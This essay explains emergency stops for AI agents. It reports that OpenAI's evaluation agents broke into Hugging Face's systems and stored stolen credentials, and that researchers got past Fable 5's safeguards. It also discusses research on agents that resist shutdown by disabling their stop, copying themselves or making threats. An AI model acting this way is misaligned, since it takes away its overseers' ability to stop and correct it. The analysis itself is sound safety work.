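| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's main systems. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access. The last action is at 14:14 UTC. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI leads to a second investigation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents, tells Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation. |

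Hugging Face ended the attack a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Language models that sort Hugging Face's security alerts had connected several signals and flagged the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

It isn't clear how long Hugging Face took to respond. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the end of the attack two days after its detection, which would mean Hugging Face detected it on Saturday, July 11. In an announcement published on a Thursday, Hugging Face said it detected the attack "earlier this week". Both could be true if the monitoring system flagged the attack at the weekend and staff began dealing with it on Monday. Hugging Face hasn't confirmed this, but it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder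 within minutes on any day.

To understand the attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the agents' log with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would normally take days. A company that plans to rely on a model in an emergency should check beforehand that the model will handle such material.

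OpenAI's failure in June was in deciding how to respond to a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a June 27 alert, which staff investigated and traced to the right evaluation. Pausing a test wastes some computing time and causes a delay, but agents that move through a network without permission could do far more harm, so by the rule above even a small chance of serious trouble would have justified a pause. However, the staff didn't have hindsight, and a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks suspicious.

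An earlier pause might not have prevented the attack. On July 5 OpenAI cut off the agents and fixed the weaknesses it had found. But it resumed the evaluations two days later, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

OpenAI didn't recognise the attack as the work of its own agents when Hugging Face announced it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert on July 19 concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, and only the investigation that followed found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials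 and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, and these clues together connected the two cases.

OpenAI then took more than a week to shut everything down. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. It stopped training and running the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version that was still in light use. A complete list of running copies, discussed in the last section, would have shortened the process.

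All three of OpenAI's alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, came on weekends, as did the entry into Hugging Face's systems. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to avoid a trigger that depends on office hours.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring the reasoning and actions of more of its models, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In August it was also building a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

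This is the same kind of deadline as in the shop example, on a larger scale. The two periods can total an hour, plus the time the pause needs to take effect. The agents carried out about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour on average, most of them within a single day. The agents could therefore take many actions in an hour, though an hour is still far shorter than the 23 days between the first alert and the block on the evaluation.

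OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew the details of the attack when it made that estimate, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the monitors raise. If there are many, responders will be under pressure to dismiss alarms quickly.

The new rule also depends on what responders count as a false alarm. The June 27 alert was accurate because agents were behaving suspiciously, so the new rule would have required staff to pause the evaluation. But a responder who considers such behaviour normal for a hacking test could still call the alert false and let the test continue.

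## When a sudden stop does harm, and how to restart

OpenAI can pause a test with little harm because nobody outside the company depends on it. Many other systems do harm when they stop. Designers of an emergency stop for such a system must decide what state the stop leaves it in and how people will restart it.

### Four kinds of stop

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, of which the escalator's is the simplest. Pressing an escalator's emergency button can make riders fall, but that risk is usually worth taking in an emergency. Routine halts use a glide stop, which brings the steps to rest within about a metre and a half.

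An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause a toxic release, so engineers fix the order of the shutdown steps in advance. Operators respond to an alarm first. If a measurement crosses a set limit, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to a safe state, with relief valves and physical containment as further protection. The automatic system runs on software, so attackers can reach it. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

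When a train stops, railways also need to stop the trains behind it, because it is in their path. In 1898 the rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway told the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail. The next driver had to stop on hearing one, and to treat the lack of any further signal as a danger signal too. A modern crew can clip a wire across both rails, which turns the signals behind the train to danger. If a passenger uses the alarm between stations, the driver can now carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

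Passengers also need to know that someone has heard them. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but they saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The refund agent's customers face no such danger, but if nobody tells them why refunds have stopped, they will write again or dispute the charge with their bank.

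AI agents need the fourth kind, the distributed stop, because their work is spread across models, tools and companies. Halting one part abruptly leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions that other systems will still carry out. Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each of these in turn. Agents don't yet have a routine comparable to the procedures that plants and railways developed over decades.

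### When stopping is the hazard

An aircraft can't stop in mid-flight. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model on March 13, 2019, with immediate effect, but it let planes already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". The flaw involved an automated flight-control system, so passengers on those planes remained at some risk until they landed, but there was no safer choice.

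A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance or cause a collision. To avoid this, it has to reach the roadside before stopping, which requires working sensors and steering. Regulators can sometimes restrict a system instead of stopping it. When the US safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas in 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the cars stayed on the road, and Tesla sent them a software update that added driver-monitoring alerts and restrictions.

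Switching a machine off can also release something it was holding in place. On July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

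Designers should therefore list what a system prevents before they add a stop to it. If the refund agent also held back orders paid for with stolen cards, stopping it might let those orders ship.

### A refund caught halfway

Suppose the refund tool takes $50 out of the shop's refund account and, 0.6 seconds later, has the payment provider credit the customer. If a stop comes between these steps, the $50 has left the shop's account but hasn't reached the customer. The agent starts a refund every three seconds, so a stop at a random moment has a 20% chance (0.6/3) of interrupting a refund between these steps.

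The shop and the provider keep separate records, so the two steps can't be handled as a single database transaction, which would either complete both or cancel both. The shop has to resolve the refund itself. It can finish the current step by crediting the customer, or take a compensating action, a new step that offsets an earlier one. Here that means putting the $50 back into the refund account and giving the claim to a clerk.

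The better choice depends on why the agent stopped. Finishing a wrong refund costs $50, while passing any refund to a clerk costs perhaps $5 of the clerk's time. Finishing is cheaper only if the refund has less than a 10% chance of being wrong. In a routine shutdown, the tool should finish. On the Saturday of the late parcels, nearly every refund in progress was wrong, and the tool should have put the money back.

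A compensating action can't erase what the agent already did. If the agent has emailed the customer to say that the money is coming, the shop can only send a second email correcting the first. A compensating action can also fail partway, so it needs a unique reference that makes it safe to repeat. Because the agent has shown that it can't be trusted with money, a clerk or a small separate program should carry out the action.

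The order of the steps matters too. Because the tool takes the money out first and pays last, a stop in between leaves the money under the shop's control. If it paid first and then updated its books, a stop could leave a payment unrecorded, and a clerk might pay again. Perez suggests that law could require a delay before certain actions become irreversible, such as by holding transfers before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. This gives people time to reverse the action after the agent has stopped.

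When an agent goes silent, staff can't assume its work has ended. An opinion piece in Gulf News points out that they have to check whether each payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped.

### Choosing between a hard and a controlled stop

A hard stop halts the system wherever it happens to be. A controlled stop first lets it finish or hand over its work, as some factory machines brake before they lose power. If the system does harm at a rate *h* while it winds down, the wind-down takes time *T*, and a hard stop would itself cause damage *D*, then a controlled stop is better when

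*hT* < *D*.

Suppose the refund agent has 30 conversations open and needs two minutes to hand them over. A hard stop would leave clerks with $90 of work sorting out those conversations. If the agent is paying wrong refunds at $1,000 a minute, the controlled stop costs $2,000, so the hard stop is much better. If the only fault is badly worded emails that cost the shop $10 a minute, the controlled stop costs $20 and is better. For a chemical plant, *D* is so large that a controlled stop is nearly always better.

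The shop can also combine the two by revoking the payment key immediately and then winding down the conversations. Blocking payments brings *h* close to zero. A separate program should send customers a fixed message, because the faulty agent might keep promising refunds.

A controlled stop needs a deadline because it relies on parts that may be broken. If the agent hasn't stopped within the two minutes, the hard stop should follow automatically. A hard stop doesn't work for aircraft or for robots that fall over without power, so they need a second, independent way of reaching a safe state.

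### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers experienced a hard stop of a model they were using. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of cyber-defenders.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. A switch can select users only by what the system already records about them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable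 way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the written order. The two sides describe the time allowed differently, though both accounts could be true. A source at Anthropic said the government had called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

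The government cited national security. The evening before, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had told officials that its researchers could get past the model's safeguards. Officials reportedly also worried about unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complain that Anthropic didn't honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity or take the matter seriously.

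Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the threat. It said the bypass was narrow, had uncovered only minor, previously known software flaws and had led to no known harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Outsiders can't properly compare the two sides' arguments, because Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in its own tests and the government disclosed no specific finding.

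The effect on customers is clearer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen mid-task and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day. A halt in the middle of such a job could leave the code only partly converted, the same problem as the halfway refund but on a much larger scale.

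Even so, this was a fairly mild test, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Few companies can have come to depend on it, and Axios gives no figure for their losses. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would probably do far more damage. Perez proposes requiring such institutions to maintain enough service during an interruption to triage patients or authorise payments.

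In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, executives from two security companies recommend listing every process that relies on a model and arranging alternatives. The advice is sound, but a substitute model may make different mistakes. If the shop keeps a second model in reserve, it has to rehearse with that model in advance. Otherwise it is safer for clerks to issue urgent refunds by hand.

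Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the export controls. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It returned first on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud companies' platforms to follow.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure applies only to this technique, and the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. The restart was orderly, but the parties worked out its conditions as they went. As late as June 27, Axios called the outcome unpredictable because the Pentagon and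 the National Security Agency still had to agree.

### How to restart

Aviation regulators set clearer conditions. The FAA gave no date for the 737 MAX's return. It lifted the grounding in November 2020, twenty months after imposing it, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying. The Boeing 787, grounded in January 2013 after two battery incidents, could fly again once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. Perez points out that neither return depended on finishing the accident investigation. The operator has to understand the fault well enough to remove the danger, which may take much less time than explaining everything that happened.

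On Sunday, before anyone resets the agent, the shop's staff first copy its logs, messages, settings, software version and queue to storage the agent can't reach, because a restart may erase some of this evidence. They then compare the log with the provider's records to find half-finished refunds and scheduled work. If they restarted the agent before checking, it might pay some of these refunds twice.

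To find the cause, staff replay Saturday's messages in rehearsal, first with the old version and then with the corrected one. The old version should fail again. If it doesn't, the replay didn't reproduce whatever caused the fault, and a good result from the corrected version is weak evidence that the correction works.

The agent then goes live at a reduced rate. The table shows what the same fault would cost at each stage if a clerk again took eight minutes to stop it:

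| Stage | Real refunds per minute | Loss in eight minutes | Time to process 300 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal at full speed | 0 | $0 | 15 minutes |
| First live stage | 1 | $400 | 5 hours |
| Second live stage | 5 | $2,000 | 1 hour |
| Full service | 20 | $8,000 | 15 minutes |

Staff move to the next stage after 300 refunds without a fault, not at a set time. As in the first rehearsal, 300 clean refunds can't rule out rarer faults. The slow stages also can't reproduce Saturday's rush, so the full-speed replay is still essential.

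Any clerk may stop the agent, but restarting it should take more than one person. The manager and the finance department already control two of the enabling switches, and someone who didn't write the correction should check the results. The programmer who repaired the agent shouldn't decide alone when to restart it, just as Boeing didn't decide when the 737 MAX was safe to fly again. The shop should name in advance everyone who must take part in a restart, because after a costly weekend there will be pressure to restart quickly.

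### When false stops undermine the real one

Every false stop makes people less willing to tolerate the next one. The train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Fear of such misuse kept Washington's escalator stop buttons unpublicised for years.

Operators can also misread familiar alarms. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in the equipment. Operators blamed a common, long-standing problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

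People also try to overturn a stop that covers too much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites these as losses that outlasted the halt.

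Workers did not disconnect a stop in any of these cases, but frequent false stops might lead them to. With the 15-second heartbeat limit described earlier, the refund agent would stop about 58 times a day for no reason. If each restart took ten minutes, the agent would be down for nearly ten hours a day, and somebody would soon bypass the heartbeat. The shop should treat each false stop as a fault to repair. If staff need a bypass, it should put the agent into rehearsal rather than leave it live without protection.

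A strict restart procedure makes this problem worse. The rehearsal and the two slow stages take a little over six hours, which at $200 an hour could cost the shop up to $1,250. If a clerk expects that loss after every stop, pressing the button is worthwhile only when the chance of a real fault is above about one in 50, instead of one in 300. The shop therefore needs a quicker way to restart after false alarms. If the manager and a second person can identify a harmless cause, such as a restarted router, and find no half-finished refunds, the agent can return directly to full service after a short rehearsal.

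## Agents with a reason to avoid being stopped

Most of the failures described so far were accidents or delays. An agent can also work against its own emergency stop if continuing to run helps it achieve its goal.

An agent can have a reason to disable its emergency stop without being afraid or conscious. Suppose a shop's refund agent can close 1,200 claims an hour and picks whichever plan closes the most. There is a 10% chance that a clerk will stop it at the start of the next hour. If it leaves the stop alone, it will close an average of 1,080 claims in that hour. If it first spends five minutes disabling the stop, it will close 1,100. A program that only compares these totals will disable the stop, just as it would choose a faster way to look up orders.

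The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Thornley, 2024). In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley points out that the argument only requires an agent that acts as if it wants something. MuZero, a game-playing program, acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent, but people can still switch it off easily because it has no information about the switch and no way to affect it. The concern is about agents that have information about the switch and a way to affect it.

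In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on may serve one while harming another. If the refund agent also lost 50 points for defying a clerk, disabling the stop would be worth 1,050 and leaving it alone would be worth more. The conclusion depends on what the agent values and how much, which the general argument doesn't establish. Researchers have seen some leading models interfere with their own shutdown in controlled settings, though Thorstad notes that all sides consider this evidence highly limited.

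Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad examines a version by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, then in a situation unlike its training, each goal that favours shutting down is matched by an equally likely goal that favours carrying on. The more ways there are to carry on, the more such goals there are. Thorstad replies that training also shapes behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* similarly objects that related results about most possible goals reveal little about how a particular agent will behave. These objections defeat the assumption that all goals are equally likely, but they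 don't show how well an agent's training about shutdown will carry over to a real emergency.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the model, the robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer by telling the person what it plans to do and letting them either allow the action or switch the robot off.

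Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The person knows which value is correct, but the robot knows only the probabilities.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 8 |

The robot does best by deferring, because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful.

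Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 2, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

The more confident the robot is that an action is good, the less often the person can be mistaken before deferring becomes worse than acting. If the robot gives the action a 95% chance of being good, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so deferring is better only when *e* is below about 9.5%. If the robot is certain that the action is good, any chance of a mistaken stop is a reason to bypass the person. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which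 shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Needless stops weaken the robot's reason to defer more than missed stops do. With the original probabilities, deferring to a person who allows everything is worth 4, the same as acting, so the robot has no reason to evade the person, but the person provides no protection. Deferring to a person who stops everything is worth 0. A shop whose clerks often press the button by mistake would therefore lose work and also weaken an agent's reason to defer.

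A robot that is more uncertain than the facts justify is less useful, so designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The model's biggest assumption is that the robot already has the person's interests as its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. The theorem doesn't help with the refund agent that counts closed claims, because that agent learns nothing about its own goal from a clerk's decision.

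Other criticisms concern what the robot learns. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent might not value learning, or might be unsure that deferring would teach it what people actually prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what the person wants and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original paper's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for arbitrary ones. Designers would still have to find out how often real people err.

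### Learning from interruptions

An agent may also learn to avoid interruptions through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody intended to teach it this. Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is also likely to bias what the robot learns.

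Another approach is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's own choices, not as part of its task. The robot should then learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how it calculates the value of an action.

Q-learning, a common method, estimates an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the value of the best next action. Another method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, even if a person forced it. Suppose going outside earns nothing by itself, the best next action is worth 1, and half the time an interruption forces an action worth 0. If future rewards count in full, going outside has a value of 1 under Q-learning and 0.5 under Sarsa. If sorting boxes is worth 0.6, only the Sarsa robot would prefer it to going outside.

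Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The Q-learning proof applies to an agent that keeps trying every action in a world with a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. They also show that an idealised agent that no computer could run can be safely interruptible, which is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption.

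The proof also requires that the button sometimes fail to interrupt the robot during learning, because otherwise the robot might never explore enough. The chance that the button works has to rise towards certainty, and *Enter the Matrix* (2017) notes that the method succeeds only if this happens slowly enough. A button that sometimes fails is acceptable in a simulator, but an emergency stop on a live machine has to work every time.

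*The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the guarantee applies only to particular learning algorithms and only in the limit of long training, so it doesn't cover an arbitrary agent already in use. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reports that policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, aren't safely interruptible by default, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so. The theorem also concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions, so an agent could still work out from a manual that a stop would prevent it from finishing its task.

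### Corrigibility

*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes safe interruption as one part of corrigibility, the property of an agent that lets its makers correct their mistakes. Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" in 2015. According to Thorstad, they wanted an agent that tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and that doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. They also wanted it to tend to repair a broken shutdown button and to preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes.

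One way to make an agent accept a stop is to compensate it for the reward it would lose. Suppose the refund agent values an hour of running at 100, and there is a 50% chance that a clerk will press the stop. The agent can reduce that chance to 10% by interfering, or raise it to 90% by provoking the clerk. The table shows how much each choice is worth to the agent for different levels of compensation:

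| Compensation for a stop | Prevent the press | Leave the button alone | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 94 | 70 | 46 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 102 | 110 | 118 |

If the agent is compensated too little for being shut down, it does best by preventing anyone from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is compensated too much, it does best by getting the button pressed. If the compensation is exactly right, the agent is indifferent, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as the best that Soares and colleagues achieved. A small error in estimating the compensation is enough to give the agent a reason to prevent or cause a press. Even an indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken button or tell anyone about it.

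*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all of the corrigibility criteria across a class of problems in which an agent can shut itself down or tamper with its own rewards. This rules out fixing the problem by adjusting the reward, but it does not rule out designs that use more than one objective.

Ordinary training might also make agents corrigible without any special mathematics. *The Veto Variable* describes an argument by Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable, so that a nearly corrigible agent would tend to correct its remaining errors. Joe Carlsmith has examined whether training instead produces agents that protect their own goals. He left the question open, and no result has settled it yet.

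### Theorems about the shutdown button

Thornley poses a narrower problem than full corrigibility. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proves three theorems about when an agent will fail to meet these requirements.

The first theorem covers the same three choices as the table, but it doesn't require the agent to assign a number to each outcome. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. According to the second theorem, an agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. According to the third, an agent that cares about later results will sacrifice some results now to influence the button later, and a more patient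 agent will sacrifice more. For example, a refund agent that values the next hour's claims at 90% of this hour's would give up as many as 900 claims now to save 1,000 in the next hour. If it valued them at 10%, it would give up at most 100.

The theorems show that an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must break at least one of their conditions, such as having consistent preferences or planning ahead by predicting its own later choices. They don't prove that every useful agent will resist a stop. Thornley checked the conditions for one that developers could feasibly train a useful agent to break, and where breaking it would keep the agent shutdownable. At first glance, none clearly met both requirements.

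Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to defying the request itself. One of the theorem's conditions excludes this second reason to comply by assuming that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

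The objection shows that a suitably motivated agent could fall outside the theorem, but this is less reassuring to a clerk who doesn't know the agent's motivations. Thorstad disputes the claim that agents about to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to stop, so he can reasonably assume that most agents would take an urgent warning seriously. A refund agent may not take a clerk's complaint about $50 payments as seriously.

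As a remedy, Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It would prefer a good hour's work to a bad hour's work, but have no preference between an hour and a day. As *Corrigibility Transformation* explains, such an agent wouldn't give up anything it values to avoid a shutdown, since all it would gain is a longer run. This approach is less fragile than the exact compensation in the table. An indifferent agent changes its choice if one option becomes slightly better, but Thornley notes that an agent that lacks a preference between two options need not.

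Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines to collect coins on small grids. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. He objects that a longer run is sometimes better. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100. An agent that chooses between them at random averages about 50, while an ordinary agent collects 100.

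This drawback matters more for an agent that has to keep itself running, such as a robot that must recharge, than for one whose running time is set by people, as in the shop's eight-hour approvals. The grid experiments don't show whether the training would work on a large agent that understands its own situation.

### An agent whose goal is to shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops an earlier idea of giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. Useful work is a secondary goal, which the AI pursues only when it can't achieve the first. The AI runs inside two barriers, a weak inner one and an outer one that is as strong as possible, with a shutdown button between them. It does its work while it is too weak to get through the inner barrier. If it becomes capable enough to worry its makers, it gets through, presses the button and shuts down.

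Any worrying ability has to be enough to get the AI through the inner barrier. For example, the designers could set up a website that triggers the shutdown when the AI visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the internet could then achieve its main goal of being shut down at once, and would have no reason to do anything else there.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that people using this method would never create a dangerous AI, on four assumptions:

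- Every dangerous combination of abilities has a weaker version that is already enough to get through the inner barrier.
- People test an AI at that intermediate level before they try a more powerful one.
- The AI does immediately get out and press the button.
- People then stop building more powerful systems.

The proof is that before any dangerous system existed, people would have tested a weaker one, seen it shut itself down, and not gone on to build a stronger one. He calls the assumptions strong and uses them mainly to show what could go wrong. For instance, an AI might delay its shutdown to finish other work, start other AIs to make sure the shutdown succeeds, or choose a destructive way to shut itself down.

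The fourth assumption seems the least likely to hold. A company whose product keeps shutting itself down has a strong incentive to reinforce the inner barrier and try again, which Conitzer warns would defeat the purpose of the safeguard. An AI might also fail to shut itself down for years, then succeed after people have come to depend on it. He presents the method as a supplement to other safeguards.

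### Keeping the stop out of the agent's control

None of these proposals yet guarantees that a working agent will accept a stop. Perez likewise finds real progress on the problem of resistance but no robust solution. This is another reason for an emergency stop that works without the agent's cooperation and that the agent has no permission to change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends such a stop.

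Besides protecting the "stopped" setting, the shop should make sure the refund agent's account can't restart its own server, issue or renew keys, or edit the external gate. The agent then can't spend five minutes disabling the stop, so it does best by getting on with its work. When deciding whether to reset the stop, staff should also rely on the provider's records and not on the agent's explanation. Otherwise the agent could still influence the stop through the people who control it.

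Outside controls alone may not be enough, because a much more capable system could find a way around them. Thornley lists some ways it might do this, including copying itself to new servers and making promises or threats. Conitzer points out that an AI can't be useful behind a completely closed barrier, and that even one that can only exchange text with people might persuade someone to let it out. If operators plan to shut a system down once it becomes dangerously capable, it may by then be able to stop them.

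This objection is weaker for the refund agent, because an off switch works well for a model on known infrastructure, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts.

The objection is persuasive for a much more capable system. If the system can defeat its outside controls, people may not get a second chance to correct its training, so its makers would need good evidence, before it goes live, that it will accept being stopped. They would also need strong outside controls, and the objection doesn't justify weakening these, since researchers can't yet supply that evidence.

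## What laws require

Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will stop when told to, so lawmakers have to make the people who build and run it responsible for stopping it. A law on stopping should specify who must have a stop mechanism, what it must stop, who may order its use and who tests it. Most AI rules settle none of these points in binding terms. Perez surveyed forty statutes, standards and company policies and found binding stopping provisions in only seven.

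### The seven binding laws

| Law | What has to stop | Who has to act | Who else can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system | The supplier builds in a stop; the organisation using the system suspends it if it suspects a risk | Authorities can order a withdrawal or recall |
| Korea's act on intelligent informatization | A running AI system or service | Its developer, provider or user, on request | The head of any central government agency |
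| Korea's AI act | Conduct that breaches the act | The company responsible | The science minister, after an investigation |
| Vietnam's AI law | A system involved in a serious incident | Its developer and provider | The responsible state agency |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Illegal content, or the whole service | The provider | Regulators |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | A service facing a major security threat | The provider | Regulators |
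| California's AI Transparency Act | A customer's use of a system that can no longer label its output | The provider, by revoking the customer's licence within 96 hours | A court can order the customer to stop |

Only the EU act, the older Korean act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop the AI system itself. The other laws provide only for stopping a service, some content or one customer's use.

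Article 14 of the EU act covers systems the act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or lending. Once the rules for these systems apply, suppliers will have to let a human overseer interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The act doesn't define a safe state or specify how to reach one. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

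The overseer works for the organisation that uses the system. That organisation must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to believe the system is risky even when staff follow the supplier's instructions. Perez objects that the law gives the organisation no independent means of finding such risks, so the duty depends on what it happens to notice.

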